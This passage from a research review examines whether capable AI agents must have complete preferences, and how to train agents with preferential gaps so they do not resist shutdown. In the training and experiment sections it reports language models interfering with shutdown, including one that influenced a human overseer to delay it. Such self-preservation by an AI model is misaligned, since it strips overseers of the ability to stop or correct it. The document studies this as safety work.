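Wentworth and David Lorell make the best-developed argument that they would. In 2019 Wentworth had argued that a group of traders with different aims could avoid exploitation without having complete preferences as a group. A colleague, Nate Soares, persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates the point with two people who share a pizza.

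| Utility of each topping | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| For John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In one example, John and David share a pizza, and strangers offer to replace it with one chosen at random. Either of them can veto a trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about whether anchovy is better or worse than these, so as a pair they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even though both would rather have pepperoni.

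Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract. Under it, John gives up his veto on changes from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on changes from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. Suppose that over 100 evenings they would have had mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni 20 times each. The contract might change this to mushroom 10 times, anchovy 20 times and pepperoni 30 times. David and John each gain one point of utility on ten of the evenings.

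Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to a single agent whose preferences have this structure. They conclude that the agent has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences, and that it keeps gaining from such commitments until a utility function describes it.

"Why Not Subagents?" lists several weaknesses of its own argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which is odd, although it could make sense if a designer or a training process set the preferences beforehand. They must also agree about which offers are likely, and they may need to revise the contract as they learn more. Another limitation is that the contract improves on Wentworth's earlier policy of refusing every trade the pair disagree about, which was already known to miss sure gains. The example shows that this policy is poor, but an agent with incomplete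 preferences might do better simply by planning.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that planning can be enough to protect an agent with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The agent considers the plans still available, keeps those it finds acceptable, and drops any that was already worse than another acceptable plan. In the sweetened version of the money pump, it compares "keep A", "take B" and "take B, then A+". It drops "keep A" because A+ is better, and it may choose either of the others.

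Petersen shows that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when it knows what is coming. He extends the result to uncertain situations, under conditions that depend on how the agent plans. The rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. Those preferences do not have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

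The rule might gradually complete the agent's preferences, because each choice limits later ones. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows the possible offers in advance, and compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it chose its direction arbitrarily.

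Some trammelling can occur when the agent receives offers it had never imagined, but Petersen proves that there is a limit. If the agent can compare options within groups, such as eggs and albums, but not between groups, it will remain free to choose between the best egg and the best album, however many choices it has made.

Wentworth accepted little of this. He argued that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences, so the rule merely completes its preferences all at once. For safety, he cares about what the agent will do after that point, including whether it will spend resources to move from one side of a gap to the other. Petersen answered that a single choice is very weak evidence of a preference. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ if it faced the same options again, so it would be wrong to say that it prefers B.

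Petersen and Wentworth partly mean different things by "incomplete preferences". Petersen means that several options are acceptable to the agent before it chooses, while Wentworth means a pattern in what the agent then does. Petersen's proofs concern the first meaning and can't show that it is the one that matters for safety. An experimenter could make progress on the second by building an agent with incomplete preferences and offering it many chances to pay to cross a gap in those preferences.

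There is also a dispute over how an agent with gaps in its preferences should choose between gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone tapes a dollar to the left box. Each box offers an even chance of the egg or the album, but the left box adds a dollar either way, which suggests that the agent should prefer it. But whichever way the coin landed, the agent is comparing the egg with the album, and a dollar doesn't settle that comparison. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent should prefer the left box because of the chances it offers.

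### Bales on the other premises

Even a convincing money pump for completeness would not settle the dispute. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that there are money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but he finds none for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. It may pay a penny to avoid even a 0.01% risk of C, or a smaller one. That might be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk of C in return, so it suffers no guaranteed loss.

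Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purpose of modeling how advanced systems behave. He says Thornley is asking whether those systems will really decide by maximizing expected utility. Bales also treats a preference as a disposition to choose, which makes it harder to say what a gap in an agent's preferences would be. The two may therefore disagree less than it seems.

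He also doubts that advanced systems will avoid all exploitation. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, but many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then one majority prefers X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Presumably the risk of exploitation is small or voting has benefits that outweigh it. Someone who wants to take advantage of a board will usually find it easier to lie to its members than to exploit their circular preferences.

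Removing inconsistencies also has drawbacks. Suppose an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing a successor. If the successor prefers A to C, it may pay to swap C for A, which the original system regards as paying to become worse off. This is a problem for Omohundro's expectation that systems will repair themselves, since a system can't remove circular preferences without giving up a preference it currently has.

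Bales still expects AI systems to face some pressure to resemble expected-utility maximizers, especially in situations they often encounter or in which someone is likely to exploit them. This view is close to Grace's, and it is a claim about degree that no proof in this dispute addresses.

### What the proofs could settle

Thornley's main point about the literature has held up. None of the theorems he examined derives completeness from avoiding dominated strategies. Petersen's result goes further, because it describes a class of agents that have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated strategies in the situations his theorems cover. Anyone who wants to restore the completeness premise now has to exclude these agents with an additional assumption, such as separability, limited foresight or a different account of what counts as a loss.

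No theorem can settle whether developers will build agents with incomplete preferences or whether training will preserve the gaps in those preferences. Thornley allows that systems trained in the usual way may become expected-utility maximizers for other reasons, and we would need experiments to find out whether they do. How we choose to use the words "defect" and "gap" partly determines whether paying to avoid extra options is a defect and whether an agent that sticks to an arbitrary plan still has a gap.

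### A theorem about powerful agents

In 2024 Wentworth conceded that something close to Thornley's claim was true and important. The classic theorems assume properties that a powerful agent doesn't obviously need to have. Proving that powerful agents maximize expected utility in any interesting sense would first require a mathematical definition of "powerful agent" that matches what people mean by the term.

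His best candidate defines power as optimization, which means pushing the world into a small set of otherwise unlikely states. He argues that this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. But the definition doesn't mention an agent, and he regards it as only one piece of a future theorem. The definition is an explication in Carnap's sense, and someone could accept the proof but doubt that the definition captures the kind of power that worries people. For example, a system might produce enormous resources and then waste most of them.

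Real systems will also be only approximately coherent, and Wentworth said he knew of no theorem about approximate coherence. He thought nobody had done the work yet. He hoped for a result relating how strongly a system steers the world to how much it must observe and how nearly coherent it must be. The simplest version had failed, but he and Lorell had some promising variations. No such theorem seems to have appeared by December 2026.

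Shah's small theorem has an easy approximate version, so approximation alone isn't the obstacle. Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, and nobody can extract more than a cent per move, on average, by leading the agent on any round trip. If we subtract a cent from each of the agent's prices, no round trip is profitable. We can then choose a starting world and define the utility of every other world as the highest total of these reduced prices along any route to it. The agent will never pay more for a move than the gain in utility plus one cent.

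This theorem about approximate coherence assumes that the agent has fixed prices and that money measures its losses. An agent that demands a very large payment for every move also satisfies the theorem, and it might never act.

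## Training agents that have incomplete preferences

Petersen proved that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated strategies, but not that anyone can build one. Since 2024, Thornley and several collaborators have been trying to train such agents so that AI systems won't resist shutdown. Their results also bear on the dispute about completeness, because a single competent agent with a preferential gap would refute the claim that every competent agent has complete preferences. Savage could dismiss choices that violated independence as mistakes, but someone predicting how competent machines will behave can only dispute whether a particular machine is competent or really has a gap.

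### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until it shuts down. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Suppose an agent makes money for its user. It prefers earning $3 in one day to $2 in one day, but it has a preferential gap between any one-day trajectory and any two-day trajectory, however much each earns.

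An agent with complete preferences might be indifferent between earning $2 in one day and earning $2 over two days. It would then prefer earning $3 over two days to earning $2 in one day, which gives it a reason to prevent an early shutdown. If the one-day trajectory earned more, it would have a reason to cause an early shutdown. Changing the earnings would not give an agent with a preferential gap between the two trajectories any preference about when shutdown happens.

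An agent can usually change only the probability of early shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that under some further conditions an agent with these preferences will ignore its effect on that probability. One condition is that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability between them. For example, someone with no preference among the ice cream flavors on a prize wheel wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the spin.

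Suppose an agent is drafting a speech. It has a 60% chance of shutting down early, when the draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of shutting down late, when it would score 9. The expected score is 6. The agent could spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the draft would then score only 3 or 8. The expected score would rise to 6.5, so an agent that maximized expected score would interfere. Thornley's agent would not, because interfering makes the draft worse no matter when shutdown comes. He expects resisting shutdown to make the result worse in this way in almost every situation.

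### A reward that discourages repetition

To train these preferences, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, have an agent play the same small game many times. Each run can be short or long, and the agent collects coins. It can't remember earlier runs. For a coin of value c in run i, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

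Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two run lengths, and the agent always collects as much as it can, so c/m is 1. If it has chosen only long runs so far, its next reward is as follows.

| Run | Earlier long runs | Reward for a long run | Reward for a short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.85 | 1.17 |

Over 64 runs, an agent that always chose the long run would earn about 19, and one that picked a length at random each time, with equal odds, would earn about 67 on average. An agent with a memory could do well by alternating, but this agent can't tell one run from another, so it has to choose at random. It also loses half the reward if it takes a coin worth 1 when a run of that length offered one worth 2, so it has a reason to collect coins efficiently. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected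 reward chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

### From one grid to language models

The first experiments used gridworlds, which are small grids with walls and coins. In the main one, a run ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

Thornley and colleagues score agents on two measures. Usefulness is the average share of coin value that the agent collects, out of the value available in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality is how evenly the agent chooses between run lengths, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 97–3 split scores about 0.2, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

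They trained ten agents with the discounted reward and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button. The others pressed it about half the time and collected the right coin in either case. The results were similar in eight other gridworlds, including one in which longer runs offered less. In another, neither kind of agent found the most valuable coin, but the agents trained with the discounted reward still split their choices evenly.

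A designer won't always know the maximum m for a real task. Thornley and colleagues therefore also trained agents without dividing by m, in a gridworld where the coin for one length was worth 1 and the other coin's value varied. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10.

These agents stored their policies in a lookup table and only ever saw one grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks. They trained each network on 976 gridworlds and tested it on 200 new ones. They also described similar choices in words and trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, on them. In June 2026, a new version of the paper added two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which chose between finishing a task on the default schedule and asking for more time. The comparison agents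 in the table were trained with the ordinary reward, except that the two larger models are compared with the same models before this training.

| Agent | Neutrality: comparison | Neutrality: discounted reward | Usefulness: comparison | Usefulness: discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based agent, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO network, new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
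| A2C network, new grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new prompts | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The networks trained with the discounted reward were more useful on new grids than the ordinary networks, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from memorizing the training grids. The language models' perfect usefulness is less impressive, because they only had to avoid options that were plainly worse.

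A more demanding test used 500 problems like the speech example, in which interfering with shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. The models had not trained on problems involving chance. After training, Qwen's average probability of interfering had fallen from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. The share of problems on which interfering was the more likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. Both models moved far in the predicted direction, but a model that fully ignored its effect on shutdown would never interfere on these problems.

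Llama also seems to have learned something slightly different from what the theory predicts. When interfering would have improved the result at every length, Qwen favored it, as it should, but Llama still tended to avoid it. Llama may have acquired a general aversion to influencing shutdown. In an earlier test, Llama-3.2-3B could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown, and training reduced the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%. Since that is close to 50%, the model may just have carried over its tendency to choose at random.

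### Whether these agents are competent

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the usefulness measure misses a large loss of performance. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An agent that always chooses the long run collects 100 coins, while one that chooses each run half the time collects 50.5 on average. Both have a usefulness of 1, and the difference grows without limit as the long run offers more coins. Thorstad compares the second agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off not having paid their taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

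Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins collected is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They avoid this measure because an agent would have to prefer longer runs to score well on it. Thornley argues that agents without this preference can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but nobody has tested that yet. Thorstad's objection is serious for a company deciding whether to use the method.

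It matters less in the dispute over coherence arguments, which concerns agents that do worse by their own standards. An agent with a gap between short and long runs doesn't regard a short run as a loss. It would regard finishing a long run with one coin as a loss if it could have finished with two, and the money pump for completeness is meant to cause that kind of loss. Usefulness measures how well the agent avoids such losses. The networks had many of them on new grids, but the ordinary networks had more, so the gaps probably didn't cause them.

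### A gap or mere indifference

A critic could say that choosing at random between lengths shows only that an agent is indifferent. The 2024 experiments couldn't fully answer this because Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each grid. In one grid, agents reliably chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another grid, other agents chose at random between that short run and the worse long run. By the sweetening test, a single agent that did all of this would have a gap.

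The later experiments come closer, because they tested the same model on many different choices. In the 1,000 test prompts for Llama-3.2-3B, the coin for the longer run was worth 1 to 25 more than the other coin. If the model had been indifferent when the difference was small, it should have reliably taken the longer run when it was large. But its average neutrality was 0.97, so it can't have chosen one length reliably in more than about 3% of the prompts.

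Someone could still interpret the model's preferences as complete by redescribing the outcomes. If the model cares about the share of the available coins it gets, it is indifferent between the best short run and the best long run. Shah's construction redescribes outcomes in the same way, and watching more choices of the same kind won't rule this reading out. If both sides agree beforehand that an outcome is a length and a number of coins, the choices show a gap in the model's preferences.

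The agent may instead have learned to value an even mixture, since that is what the training rewards. An experimenter could test for this preference by giving the agent a 90% chance of early shutdown and offering to make the chances even in exchange for one coin. An agent that wanted an even mixture would often give up the coin, while an agent with a gap in its preferences would refuse.

### More advanced agents and further training

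The argument about AI concerns sufficiently advanced agents, and its defenders can fairly say, for now, that small models answering multiple-choice questions don't qualify. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents that use computers and browse the web. The most informative experiment would train increasingly capable models with both kinds of reward and compare them on long tasks. If the models with incomplete preferences fell further behind as the tasks became harder, even with the same amount of time, that would support the defenders. If they kept up, the defenders would have to give up the claim or say what further ability would count as advanced. They should name that ability before the experiment, because otherwise they could keep raising the requirement.

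Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent never completely rules out any length, so all its choices will be between gambles with the same possible lengths. Thornley's theory gives the agent preferences between many such gambles, and the agent will behave much like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. A defender of completeness could therefore say that the gaps will rarely show in the agent's behavior. But in the speech example the agent turns down an expected score of 6.5 for one of 6, so it is not maximizing expected score given what it believes about its options.

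The gaps might also close under further training. They probably would if developers again rewarded the agent for collecting coins, since agents trained that way in the same gridworlds nearly always settled on one run length. But this would show only that agents learn to prefer longer runs when longer runs earn more reward. A better test would continue training on tasks in which the agent can't affect the length of the run, reward only the quality of its work, and measure neutrality at intervals. If neutrality declined steadily as the agent improved, that would be evidence that competence itself tends to close gaps.

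Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences would choose to complete them. This argument needs a separate test because it depends on how an agent would choose to change itself. An experimenter could tell a trained model which offers its successor will face, then let it decide whether to give up something small to have the successor trained to rank short runs against long ones. In some of the offers, a successor should miss a sure gain if it refuses every trade it has no preference about. If models usually chose the extra training, Wentworth and Lorell would have strong support. If models usually declined it and their successors avoided sure losses by planning ahead, which is possible according to Petersen's theorems, the gaps would have persisted even though the models could have closed them.

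## Fitting utility functions to the choices of language models

Cullen and colleagues trained their models to have preferential gaps, so their results show what training can produce, not what language models are like by default. Developers don't normally write a utility function for a language model or train it on the axioms. If ordinary models still made more coherent choices as they became more capable, that would be some evidence for the pressure toward coherence that Grace expects. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) reported this pattern.

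### From forced choices to a utility function

The experiment used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models and five proprietary ones. For each question, they labeled two outcomes A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with only the letter. This is a forced choice, because the model can't decline or declare a tie. They presented the outcomes in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

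There are 124,750 ways to pair 500 outcomes, too many to test. A program therefore selected each new pair to test, favoring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had been in few comparisons so far.

To turn the answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone devised in the 1920s. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that x beats y is then

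P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. Suppose a kayak has mean 1.0, a parrot has mean 0.2, and each has variance 0.32. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root is also 0.8, so the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1), or 84%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match all the answers. Mazeika and colleagues then checked how well the result predicted choices that they had left out of the fitting.

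The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Preference cycles also became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples in the largest models. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. But a low rate of cycles also requires a model to make the same choice nearly every time it compares a given pair. If a model had a stable ranking but picked the outcome it ranked higher only 90% of the time, 9% of triples would still form a cycle.

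Other tests supported the same conclusion. In larger models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues could also partly predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

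Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They got this figure by fitting curves to many answers about hypothetical choices. One reader who reran part of the experiment suspected that models were choosing which piece of news they would rather hear, since the wording left open whether the people in the other option would die. When the reader specified that they would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the fitted utilities barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or changed the labels, but none of these changes altered what the questions meant.

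### What a forced choice leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness as decisiveness, meaning how confidently a model chose between two outcomes on average. This is only a rough proxy for the axiom, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences but isn't decisive. An agent may also consistently pick one of two outcomes even though it has a preferential gap between them, which makes its preferences incomplete.

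The table uses Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. It gives the probability that each of two imaginary models chooses the first option in each pair.

| Choice | Indifferent between egg and album | Preferential gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| Egg or album | 50% | 50% |
| Egg plus a dollar, or egg | 100% | 100% |
| Egg plus a dollar, or album | 100% | 50% |

A forced choice between the egg and the album can't distinguish the two language models. The sweetening test can, but fitting Thurstone's model to the results may still obscure the difference. For example, the egg could have a mean of 0 and the egg plus a dollar a mean of 0.5, each with a variance of 0.01, while the album has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 100. The formula then predicts that a language model will choose the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg 99.98% of the time, the egg plus a dollar over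 the album 51% of the time, and the album over the plain egg 51% of the time. These predictions almost perfectly match the choices of the language model with a gap, but the fitted means rank all three options, and the fit represents the gap as uncertainty about the album's value.

Adding a dollar to the album too would expose the gap. The model would always choose the album plus a dollar over the plain album, but would still choose evenly between either egg and either album. The large variance that explains the even choices would also make the two albums hard to tell apart, so no means and variances fit all the choices. An experimenter could therefore look for gaps by making small improvements to both sides of many forced choices. A good fit to choices between 500 assorted outcomes can't replace that test, because the fitting procedure places every outcome on a single scale from the start,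 which assumes part of what Thornley and his critics dispute.

Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent may have preferential gaps, but they interpret evenly split choices as indifference, mainly because of order effects. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model expresses indifference by always giving the same letter when it has to choose, though a critic might conclude that these models have no real preferences. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict new choices markedly better.

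In their example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered A in both orders, picking whichever option came first. When they raised the money to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both orders. This is a good reply to the critic, since it shows that the order effect appears only when the options are close. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o was indifferent. If it had been indifferent at $3,000, it should have taken the money at $3,001. A model that couldn't rank the car against any sum between $2,000 and $8,000 would have given all the answers they report. The improved predictions don't distinguish the two explanations either, because averaging over the orders produces an even split whether the model is indifferent or can't rank the options.

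Other researchers interpret the same behavior in the opposite way. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts answers of "undecidable" and choices that depend on the order of the options as violations of completeness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and finds that completeness holds almost perfectly. Whether language models have complete preferences therefore depends partly on how researchers classify answers that change with the order of the options.

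### Letting models decline

The obvious remedy is to offer more answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. Models could choose one of the two values or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral, meaning "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

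These percentages aren't the share of comparisons in which models have gaps in their preferences. "Equal Preference" is a declaration of indifference, and "Depends" may be a request for details. Someone who can rank every specific outcome could still be unable to say whether truthfulness matters more than privacy in general. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are more specific, so models might decline less often there. The result does show that forcing a choice makes models rank many things they otherwise wouldn't.

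Mahajan and colleagues also compared these stated preferences with models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. They ranked the 16 values by each method and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the largest Llama 3.1 model had to choose every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could give neutral answers about the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7, presumably because its preferences were firm in the comparisons that remained. When models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they declined to choose so often that few choices were left for ranking the values. An investigator could therefore report strong or weak agreement between models' stated preferences and their choices in dilemmas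 by changing only the permitted answers.

A model that is allowed to give neutral answers may still not give one when it should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models received a list of preferences that didn't settle how two bundles compare. They almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they answered every matched question that the list did settle. A model may thus choose out of habit even when it can decline, so a low rate of neutral answers wouldn't prove that its preferences are complete.

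### Seven steps on a ladder

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made small and large improvements to the outcomes themselves. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write six variations on each, three weaker and three stronger in whatever makes the outcome worth choosing. Each outcome and its variations formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders were kept after checks by people and by GPT-5.5. They then asked models to compare every step with 30 fixed statements, repeating each comparison 20 times. If a model prefers a higher step to a lower one, the higher step should win against any given statement at least as often as the lower one does.

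A model passed the test for a ladder and a statement only if its seven win rates never fell from one step to the next. The 16 model versions passed 59.5% of the time on average. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a model without the usual later training to follow instructions, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. The models did understand the ladders, since they preferred the higher step 97.3% of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly.

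The scores didn't rise steadily with size. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. With reasoning, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that time to reason matters more than scale. The size comparison is only suggestive, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

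Their results conflict with *Utility Engineering* less than the headline figures suggest. Each curve has six steps and fails if it drops even slightly at any one of them. If each step had the same independent chance of being in order, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean about 92% of the steps were in order. That may be enough for predicting a model's next choice, but not for establishing that the model satisfies the axioms.

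The test also treats gaps in preferences oddly. A person who can't rank the egg against the album may choose the egg one day and prefer the album to the egg plus a dollar the next. This person would often fail the test, and Ajayi and colleagues would call the choices incoherent, but they are permissible by Thornley's standards. A model that always answered A would pass, because its win rate would be exactly half at every step. Most of the models' individual choices were firm, so such flat curves probably didn't dominate the results. Still, the test may either pass or fail behavior that *Utility Engineering* would count as indifference.

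*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed result. Five models each answered 12 sets of questions about moral conflicts, and their choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 sets. They followed the ranking at least nine times out of ten in only eight sets. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate how much someone would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could account for the answers. Because the models were judging other people's preferences, the inconsistency may come from poor estimation and not from the models' own values.

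### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ask in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* whether the inconsistencies are just noise. They gave seven open-weight models every possible pair from each of four lists of 50 items, varying the wording, order and labels to rule these out as causes of the inconsistencies. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

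If choices reflect a single ranking plus noise, and the noise is the same for every item, the choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, it should choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found larger violations than such noise could explain for nearly every model and list.

*Utility Engineering* uses a version of Thurstone's model that allows a different amount of noise for each outcome, so this result refutes the paper less directly than it seems to. If the album's mean in the earlier example were lowered to −0.1, the formula would predict that the egg plus a dollar beats the plain egg almost every time and that the plain egg beats the album 50.4% of the time, but that the egg plus a dollar beats the album only 52% of the time. These predictions violate strong stochastic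 transitivity, although the utilities form a single ranking.

Cycles are stronger evidence because they can't occur in Thurstone's model, where the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

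Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and that a different one may guide each answer. The probability of choosing i over j is then

P(i ≻ j) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk))],

where the sum runs over the rankings k. Here π_k is the probability that ranking k guides the answer, θ_ik is the score it gives to item i, and α_k is the chance of choosing at random. The combined choices can form a cycle even though no single ranking does, as in Bales's example of a company board that votes on three projects.

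One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car, while OLMo 3 7B's needed the equivalent of 2.4 and DeepSeek-R1 14B's needed 4.9. People's answers to similar dilemmas needed 2.6. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is uncertain, because the method allowed at most five rankings and was less reliable with five when Chawla and colleagues tried it on artificial data. In most cases, several rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting at least as well as one ranking did, with the largest gains for the runaway car and the isotopes.

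An agent with preferential gaps that acts as if it had several utility functions would also produce several rankings. But the rankings needn't reflect values at all. When ranking the 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, which was confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between related items could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models. Looking for the rankings in the models' reasoning or internal activity would be a good next step.

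### Offering models what they prefer

All these experiments test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, test whether the preferences behind the answers affect anything else the model does. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies and saving various numbers of animals, or of people of different nationalities and religions. The fitted utilities predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, so by this measure the models were very coherent.

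The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, a model wrote two versions, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models, given no information about the rewards, judged which version was better. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 such pairs and ran three further comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work.

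| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as the reward, or a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Exhortation to make the greatest effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", or "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as the reward, or no stated reward | 40.5% |

The 51.2% figure is indistinguishable from chance. The preferred reward produced no reliable gain in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the exhortation produced one in 25.

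An expected-utility maximizer wouldn't necessarily write better for a better reward. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 20% to 25%, the preferred outcome has utility 10, the less preferred one has utility 2, and losing has utility 0. The extra effort then adds 0.5 to expected utility if the reward is the preferred outcome and 0.1 if it is the other. If the effort's disutility is less than 0.1, the model will make the effort for either reward, and if it is more than 0.5, the model will make it for neither. The choice of reward should affect quality only if the disutility is between 0.1 and 0.5.

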